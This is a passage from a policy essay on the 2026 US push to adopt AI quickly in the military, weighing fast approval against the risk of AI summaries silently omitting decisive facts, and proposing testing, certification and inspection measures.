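American policy in 2026 has concentrated on adopting AI faster. The Pentagon's January strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. It also created a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that aren't set by law. On May 1 the department raised the number of AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. In June a presidential memorandum called for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for making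 AI reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum didn't name an office responsible for making AI reliable and controllable or direct any money to that aim.

There are serious arguments for approving new models quickly. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the policy, accept that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, and they argue that military advantage depends on how widely a force uses a technology. Testing a system once and then approving it indefinitely doesn't suit models that change every few months. Newer models also tend to keep more of the source, so a unit that waits a year for approval may meanwhile use a summarizer that omits more. Without a machine summary, units often rely on a tired officer who has read fifteen of forty messages.

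They object that a 30-day deadline can defeat its own purpose. If nobody has established how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and then work around it. For summaries, too much trust seems at least as dangerous, because unmarked omissions give operators little reason for distrust.

Thirty days may be enough for a useful test. At half an hour per summary, three people could check 1,000 summaries for missing decisive facts in about a month. They would spend most of that time reading old messages and marking the decisive facts, and could reuse the marked messages to test the next model. The lack of anyone assigned to do this work is a bigger obstacle than the deadline.

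CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a decision-support system. It also recommends that operators train on the system's limits and, for lethal operations, pass an examination. Units should recertify regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI, and document errors and harm. Training alone may do little about omissions, since it didn't help the students in Skitka's study notice unannounced events. Regular certification looks more promising if it includes summaries with a decisive fact removed.

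Congress has mostly asked questions so far. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that in September three Democratic senators asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the Minab strike and the false report about the Chinese ship. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Investigations like these start from a known failure. To find omissions that caused no visible harm, inspectors would also need to compare a random sample of ordinary summaries with their sources, which requires the military to keep both.
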